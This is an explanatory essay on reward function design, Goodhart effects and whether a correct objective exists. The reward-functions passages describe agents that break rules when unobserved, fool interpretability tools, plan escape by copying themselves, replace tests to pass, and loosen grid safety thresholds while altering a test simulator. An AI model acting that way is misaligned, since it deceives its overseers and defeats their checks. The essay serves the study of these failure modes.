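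Wentworth thinks that at least some concepts can be carried over from one model of the world to another. Trees occur in many places, and examining one helps to predict others, so even an alien with a very different model would have a reason to notice the pattern. His later work seeks a mathematical account of such concepts. In an example from *Natural Latents*, Alice draws random purple and green lines, and Bob gets a copy with only the green ones and adds purple lines of his own. Someone who wants to predict Bob's picture from Alice's needs to remember only the green lines. The hope is that different minds will settle on the same concepts because they all need to remember the same things. This is plausible for trees and diamonds, but less clear for words such as "fair" and "clean", or for chairs, which differ greatly in shape and material and have in common mainly that people sit on them.

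### Reading behaviour or reading thoughts

Reward functions also differ in whether their input includes the agent's internal state. Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. Almost every reward function in the research literature is behaviorist, from winning at chess to a rating of a chatbot's answer. His earlier essay *The technical alignment problem* notes that the POMDP framework allows no other kind. One exception is a curiosity reward, which an agent receives for encountering things it did not expect. Another would be a reward based on an interpretability tool, which detects what a neural network represents internally.

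Byrnes argues that behaviorist rewards will eventually produce AI systems that pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control. The agent can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying. Suppose an overseer catches 95% of rule-breaking, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for breaking a rule unnoticed, −10 for breaking it and getting caught, and 0 for keeping it.

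| Policy | Average reward per opportunity |
|---|---|
| Always keep the rule | 0 |
| Always break it | −9.45 |
| Break it only when nobody will notice | 0.05 |

Raising the penalty makes the middle policy worse and leaves the order of the other two unchanged. Byrnes expects that an agent that learns to break rules unnoticed in small ways will generalise to breaking them in large ways, such as secretly copying itself onto the internet to gather money and power.

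He thinks deliberate traps do not solve this. A prisoner punished for several failed escapes learns only which attempts fail. He still wants to leave, and he will go if a riot leaves the gates open.

Byrnes says that his simplest argument for this outcome is not airtight, because reinforcement learning does not generally find the policy with the highest reward. The advantage in the table is also small, and it exists only if the agent can tell when nobody is watching. One commenter said that AI overseers need only be good enough that the agent cannot systematically exploit them. Byrnes answers that such overseers may keep an agent from misbehaving, but the agent would still want to. His claim is about what the agent would do if it were certain of getting away with it.

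Another objection is that training rewards only what happens within a limited period, which is short in current training. Seizing power then raises the agent's score only if the benefit comes within that period. Byrnes replies that people plan over periods far longer than any they have experienced. His ten-year-old, for example, has a career plan for the next 30 years. This reply works better for the systems he mainly has in mind, which would learn and plan as brains do, than for present language models. He applies the argument to language models only if most of their competence comes to depend on reinforcement learning, which he did not think was true in 2025.

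*Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) explains why a reward function might take an agent's thoughts as input. If evolution gave an animal's brain only a circuit that made the sight of a big spider unpleasant, the animal would learn that it feels better with its eyes closed, even with the spider still in the room. Byrnes argues that the human reward system also responds to the thought of a nearby spider, so closing one's eyes brings no relief. Closing one's eyes is a simple delusion box, and the solution resembles Hibbard's because both use the agent's beliefs as the input.

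But Hibbard assumed that the agent's model would keep fitting the evidence whatever the utility function. In a neural network, the training that raises reward can also change the beliefs that the reward function takes as input. The system might learn to represent its plans in a way that gets a high score from the interpretability tool. One reader of Byrnes's argument observed that a policy of "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" would then include fooling the tool. Byrnes partly agreed, saying that the argument applies to some rewards of this kind, including curiosity, and that many plans to reward a system for its thoughts would fail. Reading a system's thoughts lets the designer distinguish agents that behave alike for different reasons only as long as the readings are accurate.

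### Tests, preference models and rubrics

In 2025 and 2026, developers of large language models have used several kinds of reward function together. For mathematics and programming, a program compares the model's answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests and gives 1 if all of them pass. This objective is written down line by line, but its input is only a few outputs from code that should work on every input. Byrnes describes a reward for passing tests that a model could also earn by replacing the tests with code that always reports success.

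For most writing and advice, no program can check the result. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argued that people can't adequately describe their values in any set of rules, and that AI systems should learn them statistically. Developers do something similar with a preference model, a neural network that reads a request and an answer and returns a number. To train it, they show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. A standard method adjusts the scores r(A) and r(B) to fit

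P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If text A scores 1 point more than text B, the preference model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. With a gap of 2 points, it predicts about 88%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change them. The model can learn distinctions that nobody could put into code, but it learns them from people who saw only the text. If those people preferred a confident falsehood because they didn't recognise it as false, a high score for confident falsehoods fits the data.

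Developers also use language models as graders. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares pairs of answers using written principles, and its choices help train a preference model. A rubric is more specific than these principles. For a question about chest pain, it might give 5 points for telling the person to seek urgent care, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and −4 for naming a drug without a warning. The grader identifies which items apply, and the reward is the sum of their points.

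With a rubric of this kind, the reward function consists of the rubric, the grader's instructions and the grader's billions of parameters. It is as definite as any other program, since it assigns each answer a number, or a probability for each possible number if the grader's output is partly random. But the designer wrote only a page of it, and she cannot tell from that page which answer would score highest. She needs to know this to judge whether the objective is safe to maximise.

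In training, the number the grader returns is the reward, unless somebody checks it and steps in. Laws also depend on their readers, but lawyers can argue that a judge misread a statute, and a higher court can overturn the judgment.

The grader's interpretation of the rubric may still be better than anything the designer could have programmed. A rubric works like Hibbard's descriptions, which the agent has to match with something in a learned model, but here the learned model is the grader's. Modern language models have learned from vast amounts of text what people ordinarily mean by "polite" or "urgent". This solves much of the matching problem that Hibbard left open for everyday cases. It helps less where people use a word in different ways, or where an answer is unlike anything people have written about.

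The grader's input is also limited to what the developers give it. If that is just the final answer, the sentence "I ran the tests and they all passed" looks the same whether or not it is true. The developers can add a record of the commands the model ran, which brings the input closer to the state of the world, but the record is still only an observation of that state.

When developers replace the grader with a newer model, they change the reward function even if the rubric stays the same. De Blanc's agent faced a similar change when it learned about the fifth cell. The developers can compare the two graders' scores on a large set of existing answers, but graders that agree closely on those could still disagree on the unusual answers that training may produce.

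A commenter on *Reward Function Design* asks why anyone who had perfectly expressed the right motivation in code would still use a reward function, when they could build that code directly into the system's planner. Developers can do something similar with written principles by giving them to the model they are training and asking it to follow them. They then rely on that model's reading of the principles instead of the grader's.

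## Maximising a reward function that is slightly wrong

Even if a reward function has a suitable input and the robot can't tamper with it, some of the numbers it assigns will be wrong. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts such errors into three kinds. The cleaning robot's designer might give speed too much weight compared with thoroughness, measure cleanliness by the amount of dust collected, or count only the cleanliness of the ground floor.

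Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives exams as an example. Marks normally rise with knowledge, but students with enough to gain from high marks may start cheating, which raises their marks without adding to their knowledge. A designer who knows her proxy reward is imperfect therefore needs to know how close it has to be to the intended reward before it is safe to maximise.

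### Pairs of rewards that never disagree

A very strict standard is that raising the proxy should never lower the intended reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected value of one and lowers that of the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable, and the designer doesn't need to know how training will proceed.

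Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and earns a separate reward for each.

| Intended reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy ranks the attic above the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen |

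Leaving out the kitchen does no harm in the first row, but leaving out both the kitchen and the bedroom does in the second. The last two rows have the same proxy, and a slight increase in the kitchen's true value is enough to make the pair hackable.

The two unhackable pairs are unhackable only if the robot either always or never cleans each room. In the first row, a robot that cleans each room on half of all days has an expected proxy reward of 1 and an expected intended reward of 1.5. If it stops cleaning the kitchen and cleans the attic on 51% of days, the proxy reward rises to 1.01 and the intended reward falls to 1.01.

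Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens with almost every pair of rewards in every finite MDP. When policies can randomise, a pair is unhackable only if the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them values all policies equally. The reason is that expected reward is linear in how often things happen:

V(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F_π(s, a)

Here F_π(s, a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later occasions discounted. A policy that takes every action with some probability can be changed slightly in any possible direction. Suppose one such change leaves the proxy's total the same but lowers the intended total, as giving up on the kitchen does. Adding a much smaller change that raises the proxy's total, such as a little extra work in the attic, makes the two rewards disagree, because the intended total still falls overall. Ruling this out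 requires that every change that leaves one total the same also leaves the other the same. One total is then a rescaled and shifted copy of the other, so the two rewards rank policies either identically or in exactly opposite orders, and opposite orders are hackable.

Considering only policies that score well on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because both sets still contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

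For a finite set of policies, however, a proxy can differ from the intended reward without ever reversing how it orders two policies. Such a proxy exists for any intended reward, as long as at least two of the policies have different visit counts, and it does not value all the policies equally. The proof gradually changes the intended reward into one that reverses the order of some pair of policies. Just before the first reversal, two policies that had different values become equal, and the reward at that point is the proxy. The result covers deterministic policies, since a finite MDP has only finitely many of them. But the proxy may not be much simpler than the intended reward. In one world with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found that a proxy that only removes distinctions can make at most two of the four deterministic policies equal without making them all equal.

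The paper concludes that even a reward for a narrow task such as cleaning is a proxy for everything else the robot's owner values, and the theorem implies that this proxy is hackable.

### From hackable to unsafe

Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A pair of reward functions counts as hackable even if their disagreement is tiny, and even if no training process would ever reach it. In their example, a reward for washing dishes gives too low a rank to a policy that leaves the dishes dirty but solves climate change. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find that policy.

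A hackable proxy can be safe to maximise. Suppose the owner values each of three rooms at 1, and the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 0.1 for each of the other two. The pair is hackable because the proxy ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. But cleaning the whole house is the best policy under both rewards. An unhackable proxy may be useless. A reward of 0 for everything never ranks one policy above another, so it can't reverse the owner's ranking, but a robot can maximise it by doing nothing.

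The theorem therefore shows that the designer can't guarantee safety from the reward functions alone, and has to look at what the agent can do and how it searches. It doesn't show that a slightly wrong reward is unsafe to maximise. For example, the proxy of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 stops being harmless if the robot's battery lasts long enough to clean either the attic or the other two rooms, but not all three. The rewards are the same as before, but the best-scoring robot now cleans the attic and leaves two rooms dirty.

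### What happens to omitted features

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this kind of competition. It models a state of the world as a list of features, each of which people want more of. Each feature has a lowest possible value, and the features can't all be high at once because resources are limited. The proxy increases with some features and doesn't depend on the others.

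They prove that if a system maximises such a proxy and settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest value. If one were any higher, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy counts.

Their main example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the platform starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, and always keeps the sum of the squares at 100 and the two features in each pair equal.

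| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises true utility, and the platform reaches the best possible state in the second row. After that, every further gain on the proxy lowers true utility. The final gain of 0.14 on the proxy lowers it by about 1.86.

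Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also have a stronger result. They assume that moving far enough in any direction leads to states that are impossible or very bad, which tends to happen when each feature has diminishing returns or takes more and more resources to increase. Under this assumption, if a feature omitted from the proxy can fall low enough, maximising the proxy pushes true utility below any given level.

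In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth points out how much depends on the condition that the feature "can fall low enough". In his example, the features are happiness, x, and beauty, y, neither can fall below 0, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. A system that maximises happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. True utility, x + y, falls from 6 to 4.25 if the system started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each. In both cases it could have reached about 6.64. The result also doesn't cover utility functions with a lowest value, and Neth objects that proxies can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He prefers the weaker assumption that in the best possible states, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. That is enough to show that maximising the proxy misses the best states, but not that it leaves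 people worse off than they were.

A proxy that includes every feature can still trade them off at the wrong rate. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider a restaurant agent rewarded for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Any state in which neither can rise without the other falling maximises some proxy that increases with both. This includes the state where the agent serves as many meals as possible and nobody enjoys them.

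The loss of true utility depends on the size of the error. Suppose the recommendation platform's proxy counts all four features but gives diversity and well-being a weight of 0.1 instead of 1. Maximising it yields a true utility of about 15.5 out of a possible 20. With a weight of 0.8, the result is about 19.9. Here a 20% error in two of the weights reduces true utility by less than 1%, because trading one feature for another near the best state barely changes it.

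One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is to make the system keep every omitted feature constant. If the platform starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two features at 5, it raises revenue and engagement to 5 and stops at the best state. But if the other two start at 7, it can't improve anything, because the budget is already used up. This remedy also requires the system to protect features that nobody has told it about.

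The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. The designers reward the features where extra resources do the most good, and switch to others when those catch up. On the platform, these are the features with the lowest values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this produces steady improvement as long as the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with the updates, and doesn't hinder the designers.

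### Errors in rarely seen cases

Designers who can't list the features or their weights may instead learn a reward function from people's judgements. Training keeps the reward model's average error low on the kinds of case that are common in the data. But a system that maximises the learned reward may move to cases that are rare in the data, where the model can be badly wrong with little effect on its average error. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas's summary of work for a 2025 conference, calls the result an "error-regret mismatch", where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one.

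His example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. It could give a harmful answer in endless styles, such as one that replaces every space with a cat emoji. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, this style makes up a millionth of the training data, and the reward model gives it 1 when the correct reward is 0. The mistake adds only 0.000001 to the average error. But a chatbot that maximises the learned reward may still answer every such request in that style, with the largest possible regret.

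If the data include every possible case, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. However, the rarer the rarest case is, the smaller the error has to be, and in a realistic setting some cases are extremely rare. Collecting different data may not help. If harmful answers can come in a million styles, at least one style makes up no more than a millionth of the harmful answers in any dataset. Lukas and his co-authors show that when there are enough separate ways to behave badly, no distribution of training data is safe. Similar negative results hold when developers add a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy, as they usually do.

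In these worst-case results, a dataset is unsafe if even one misleading reward model would fit it, however unlikely training is to produce that model. A neural network that has learned to give low scores to bomb instructions in several languages will probably also give them low scores when they contain emoji. Lukas agrees that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and offers the mismatch only as a possible explanation of jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to give answers it should refuse.

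Cross and colleagues ask a similar question about an agent's values. They examine Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 claim that human value is fragile, meaning that optimising the world for a slightly wrong description of human values may produce a result worth very little. Their simplest model has finitely many states, each worth between 0 and 1, and testers can guarantee that the agent's values differ from people's on at most a certain share of those states. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it harder and harder always brings human value down to its lowest level.

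If people consider no state perfect, an agent that misvalues a single state can cause a catastrophe. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The last setting causes a crash. An agent could agree with people about the first three settings but value the crash at 1, and it would then choose the crash. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and one such error would still be enough to cause a crash.

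The result is less bleak if some states are perfect. The agent can't value the worst state above 1, so a catastrophic proxy also has to be wrong about every perfect state. If 200 of 1,000 states are perfect, the proxy has to be wrong about at least 201 states, the worst one and the 200 perfect ones.

In their second model, which has a continuous range of states, a catastrophic proxy exists however strict the test is. The proxy follows human values almost everywhere but has a spike at the worst state, too narrow for the test to rule out. Cross and colleagues admit that this proxy isn't particularly natural, and that they have shown only that such proxies exist. Working out how likely such proxies are would require assumptions about which value functions training tends to produce.

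### A small error that changes the best policy

A small error in a reward function can do great damage even when it isn't confined to rare cases. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a world of only three states. These states can represent the work of an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, which is one of the paper's illustrations.

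The therapist earns 0 while it waits for a patient, and each step has a 1% chance of bringing one. A session of exercises is unpleasant and earns −1. After one session, the therapist can either cure the patient, which earns 1,000, and go back to waiting, or repeat the exercises any number of times. If it cures every patient after one session, it spends an average of 102 steps on each: 100 waiting, one on exercises and one on the cure. It therefore earns an average of 999/102, or about 9.8, per step.

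Suppose the proxy also gives a reward of x for each session, because exercises lead to cures. Repeating sessions forever earns x per step, while curing patients earns (1,000 + x)/102 per step, so repeating sessions earns more when x is above about 9.9. The therapist that maximises the proxy cures everyone when x = 9, but when x = 10, which is just 1% of the reward for a cure, it never cures anyone and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

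This world is so sensitive because the agent can't visit the high-reward state often and can stay in an unrewarding state on the way to it. The safe way to reward progress, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), avoids the problem because it gives no substantial reward for staying in place.

Errors of this kind arise easily when a system learns a reward from people's choices. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste, or dislike it but care about her health. The standard method assumes that people compare two clips of behaviour by the reward within each clip, but they probably also think about what will happen next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps by their long-term value, the method learns that value, up to a constant, instead of the reward. In their three-state world, maximising the learned function leads to the worst policy if the final reward is large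 enough.

They also point to a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. However, their theorem covers only the three-state world, and they expect real learned rewards to mix means and ends less neatly than their definition requires.

The jump between x = 9 and x = 10 has a geometric explanation, which Karwowski and colleagues develop for MDPs in general. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its visit counts F(s, a). These points fill a shape with flat sides, and every corner is a deterministic policy. A reward function is a direction, and its best policy is the corner farthest in that direction. If the direction turns slightly, the same corner usually remains the farthest. Past a critical angle, a different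 corner is the farthest, and it may be a long way from the first.

How close a proxy has to be therefore depends on the environment. The recommendation platform lost very little intended reward from an error in the weights, because its set of possible states has a curved edge. If the set has flat sides, an error may not reduce the intended reward until it passes a critical angle, when the loss suddenly becomes large. The designer can't tell whether her error is past that angle without knowing both the intended reward and the environment. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tested nine faulty proxies in four environments and found that behaviour sometimes changed abruptly as models became more capable. According to Skalse and colleagues, five of the nine led to reward hacking.

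### Stopping before the maximum

In the recommendation example, a platform that stopped optimising halfway would have done better than one that continued to the maximum. Karwowski and colleagues tested how common this is in small grid worlds, decision trees and randomly generated MDPs. They drew pairs of random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and blended it with the other to make proxies at various distances from it. As they optimised each proxy more strongly, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. This percentage is weak evidence of how often real systems would show the same pattern, because the rewards were random and the environments were small.

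Their geometry explains why the true reward rises and then falls. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, the first steps of training nearly always increase both. Eventually the path reaches a side of the shape and has to turn along it, and the new direction may lead away from the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues proved that a designer who knows an upper limit on the angle can stop training early enough to avoid any loss of true reward. But she needs to know that limit, and she may give up reward unnecessarily, since the true reward did not fall in about four-fifths of the cases.

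Limiting optimisation can also protect against rare errors in the proxy. Suppose a designer chooses among a million candidate policies. A thousand of them are worth 10 and score 10 on the proxy. One is worthless but scores 20 by mistake, and the rest are worth 0 and score 0. Picking the highest-scoring policy always gets her a worthless one, while picking at random from the thousand highest-scoring policies gets her a good one 99.9% of the time. A quantilizer is an agent that chooses this way, at random from the top-scoring share of its options.

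In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw on mathematical results showing that the effect of optimising a proxy depends mainly on whether its extreme errors are more or less common than extreme values of the goal. If extreme errors are rarer, optimisation remains useful. As they become more common, optimising harder first stops helping and then makes things worse. They argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy for complex preferences leaves so much unconstrained. They add that nobody can find the turning point in advance without a mathematical description of the goal, and conclude that developers need to limit optimisation.

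The mathematical results cover only particular families of probability distributions, so the claim about the default is a judgement. Designers can sometimes notice the turning point as they reach it by having people check the system's work during training. That is harder when the work is too complex to check or when a mistake would be irreversible. Maier and colleagues also stress that training never satisfies its objective exactly, because data, computing power and model size are limited. They count this as a further source of error, but the same limits may keep a system away from the proxy's most extreme and dangerous optimum.

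*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar view of objectives that score only outcomes. It describes a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. The agent also alters the simulator that tests its code. An agent acting at random would be very unlikely to do either, because both require competence. A designer who knew about these two tricks could forbid them, but the paper argues that there are too many others to list in advance.

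They also prove what they call "Goldilocks' law". For any amount of information about what the designer wants, however small, some proxy containing that much information will, if optimised to the right degree, do better than the best policy chosen without any information. The result requires that some uninformed policies turn out better than others, and that optimisation is limited by penalising the agent for moving away from those policies. Developers do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning, or end the training early.

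Like the negative theorems, Goldilocks' law is an existence result. It doesn't specify how strong the penalty should be, and any penalty also limits the good that the system can do. Marklund and colleagues leave open when a system is safe after training ends. Its parameters no longer change, so it isn't explicitly optimising its reward, but some researchers worry that it may still act as if it were.

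## Whether there is a correct objective to write down

Measuring how far a proxy falls short requires an intended reward to compare it with. The sixth condition for a safe objective was that there is a determinate goal to write down. Five arguments cast doubt on this condition or on whether designers could ever meet it. If sound, some would show that no correct objective exists, while others would show only that people can't find it, write all of it, keep it up to date or convey it to a machine.

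### Many goals fit the same behaviour

If people can't say exactly what they want, a system might work it out from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning tries this, usually by assuming that people choose the best actions for their goals apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the system has to infer their goals and their mistakes together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a "planner" that turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases.

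1. A system that infers someone's goals sees only what that person does.
2. Whatever the person does, every possible reward function fits it when combined with a suitable planner.
3. Preferring simple explanations does not pick out the right pair.
4. The system has nothing else to go on.
5. Therefore the system cannot learn the person's goals, however long it watches.

Suppose a woman eats fruit on weekdays and cake at weekends, and a household robot has to decide what to serve her.

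| What she wants | How she plans | What the robot should serve |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly what she eats | Perfectly | Fruit on weekdays, cake at weekends |
| The opposite of what she eats | She always picks the worst option | Cake on weekdays, fruit at weekends |
| Nothing in particular | By fixed habit | Anything |
| Fruit every day | Well, except that she gives in to temptation at weekends | Fruit every day |

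All four explanations predict the same meals for ever, so watching more meals won't show which one is right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever the robot does, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half the largest possible. If the right dish scores 1 and the wrong one −1, a robot that tosses a coin averages 0, so its shortfall is 1, half the largest possible shortfall of 2.

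Simplicity here means a short program, as in AIXI's prior. Any pair that fits the behaviour can be used to reproduce it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The first three explanations are about that simple, since each needs only the list of meals and a few lines of code. Explaining real people's mistakes takes a much longer program. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue from such cases that a realistic pair is more complex than the absurd ones, but they offer this as a conjecture. They do prove that, in a reasonable programming language, reversing both the goal and the planner of any pair gives another pair of similar length, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether the woman likes fruit or hates it.

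The fourth premise is the one to doubt, as Armstrong and Mindermann do themselves. People face the same problem, yet they often agree about when a friend is giving in to temptation, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. Designers could build such "normative assumptions" into a system. Even one might help a lot, such as the assumption that what people say about their goals is mostly true. If the woman said she wished she ate less cake, the robot could then treat her statement as evidence of what she wants. Without that assumption, her statement is just more behaviour, and the robot could not rule out that she always says the opposite of what she wants.

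These assumptions still won't give a unique answer. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. The argument shows that goals can't be learned from behaviour alone, but it leaves open how closely behaviour and shared assumptions together can determine them.

### Convictions that contradict one another

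Better inference would not help if people's beliefs about good outcomes are inconsistent. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) makes this argument about systems that weigh lives against each other, such as software that allocates doctors' time.

1. A correct objective has to agree with people's firm convictions about which outcomes are better.
2. No ranking of outcomes agrees with all of these convictions.
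3. An objective function ranks all the outcomes it covers.
4. Therefore no objective function that covers these outcomes is correct.

The second premise rests on theorems from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One of the simplest, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, can be illustrated with four populations, where welfare above 0 means a life worth living.

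| Population | People and their welfare |
|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 90 |
| B | 1,000 people at 91 and a million at 1 |
| C | 1,001,000 people at 2 |
| D | 1,001,000 people at 3 |

B seems at least as good as A, because the original people are better off and the extra lives are worth living. C seems at least as good as B, because everyone is equal and a great many people gain while only a few lose. If a million seems too few, the argument works with a larger number. D is better than C, because everyone in it is better off. But many people are convinced that some very happy population, such as A, is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, such as those in D. Together, these judgments imply that D is better than A and that A is at least as good as D, so no function can assign the populations numbers that fit all of them.

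The familiar objectives avoid the contradiction by rejecting one of these convictions. Total welfare is about 3 million in D and 90,000 in A, so an agent that maximises the total prefers D. Average welfare falls from 90 in A to about 1.1 in B, so an agent that maximises the average prefers A to B. It also makes much worse choices. Given a population of ten people at 10, it would rather add one tortured person at −10, which gives an average of 8.2, than a hundred people at 5, which gives an average of 5.5.

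Kenneth Arrow proved a result of this kind in social choice theory, showing that no satisfactory voting rule turns individual rankings of options into a ranking for society. Eckersley sets this result aside because it assumes that nobody can compare the strength of different people's preferences, and an AI system might be able to. He thinks the population theorems are harder to escape. Learning from human feedback doesn't avoid them, because supervisors who compare the four populations two at a time may give the same circular answers.

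But if four convictions contradict one another, at least one is mistaken, and a correct objective need not satisfy it. The philosopher Michael Huemer, for instance, defends the view that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a small, very happy one. Eckersley replies that adopting any such view now would be irresponsible, because people are so uncertain and there is so little political agreement. That is a good reason not to build one into a hospital's software. It shows that nobody is yet entitled to say which objective is correct, but not that no correct objective exists.

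Eckersley's own proposal is to make the objective uncertain. One way is to drop the completeness axiom and let the system treat some outcomes as incomparable. At least two of the four comparisons then have to stay open, because any three settle the fourth. Another way is to give each comparison a probability. The four convictions form a cycle, so they can't all be right, and their chances of being wrong must add up to at least 1. At least one conviction therefore has a chance of 1/4 or more of being wrong. Under either approach, the system still has to act. It could do nothing, ask for help or choose at random, but Eckersley considers none of these ideal.

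### Contracts with gaps

Most tasks don't require anyone to compare populations, but they can still go wrong in ways that nobody thought of. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function with an employment contract. A complete contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every state of the world, and economists have long regarded this as impossible in practice. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. Applied to objectives, the argument is this:

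1. A safe objective gives acceptable scores in every situation that the agent might meet or bring about.
2. Designers cannot foresee and describe all of these situations.
3. An objective gives acceptable scores only in situations that its designers foresaw and described.
4. Therefore designers cannot write a safe objective.

*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models. A complete contract would have to give the right reward for every possible answer to every possible request. The paper calls this "practically infeasible". A model that builds its answers from 50,000 word fragments has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 fragments each.

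The third premise is true of a list of cases but not of functions in general. A reward of 1 for winning at chess covers games that nobody has imagined. Ordinary contracts also work despite their gaps, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why using the example of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. A vase appears in its path, the reward function doesn't account for vases, and the robot knocks it over. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase because law and custom add implied terms to her contract. If she broke it, she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed.

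Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will also need to draw on norms outside the reward function. The system needs to be able to work out what the people around it would say about its actions, because writing all of a community's norms into the reward function is, they think, as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, if the boxes hold equipment for emergency patients, nobody minds a broken vase, unless the patients believe that the vase is sacred and that breaking it will anger the gods.

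An objective such as "move the boxes as a considerate worker here would" covers cases that its designers never thought of, but its meaning depends on how the system or its grader interprets local norms, as with a rubric. An agent that tries to maximise its score would prefer a lenient interpretation. A human worker might too, but her employer, the courts and her own conscience limit how far she can go, and somebody would have to build equivalents for the robot.

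Employers also leave gaps in contracts on purpose. They may expect to know more later, or worry that rewarding one task will draw effort away from others. A school might pay teachers a fixed salary, even though it could easily pay them by their pupils' test scores, because it also wants them to teach creative problem-solving, which is hard to measure. Likewise, a designer who measures one part of a goal more accurately may end up with a worse objective.

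### A fixed target in a changing world

The norms that fill these gaps change over time, partly because of AI. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that this change makes any fixed specification of values fail. His argument combines three philosophical problems.

1. Records of what people choose do not establish what they ought to value.
2. Human values conflict, and no common scale measures them all.
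3. AI systems change the world in ways that alter what concepts such as honesty and consent mean in practice.
4. A closed specification, meaning one that does not change in response to the system's own operation, has no lasting answer to these problems.
5. Therefore no closed specification is enough by itself to keep a very capable, autonomous system aligned.

He supports the fourth premise by arguing that each known remedy runs into one of the other problems. Collecting more data about people's choices produces a record of conflicting values. Keeping several objectives separate postpones the conflict until the system has to act, when something must decide between them. Both remedies go out of date as the system changes its surroundings. In one of his examples, designers train an assistant to get people's approval before it does anything important. People grow attached to the assistant and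 approve things they would once have refused. The assistant has the explicit approval its designers asked for, but it is no longer clear that this approval is free consent.

Spizzirri does not object to formal specifications as such, since every institution and mind relies on specifications of some kind. He calls a system closed if its objective and the concepts it uses to interpret that objective are both fixed, even if its parameters keep changing. Retraining such a system every month only replaces one fixed target with another. He thinks closed specifications are often adequate for tools with limited tasks and outside monitoring.

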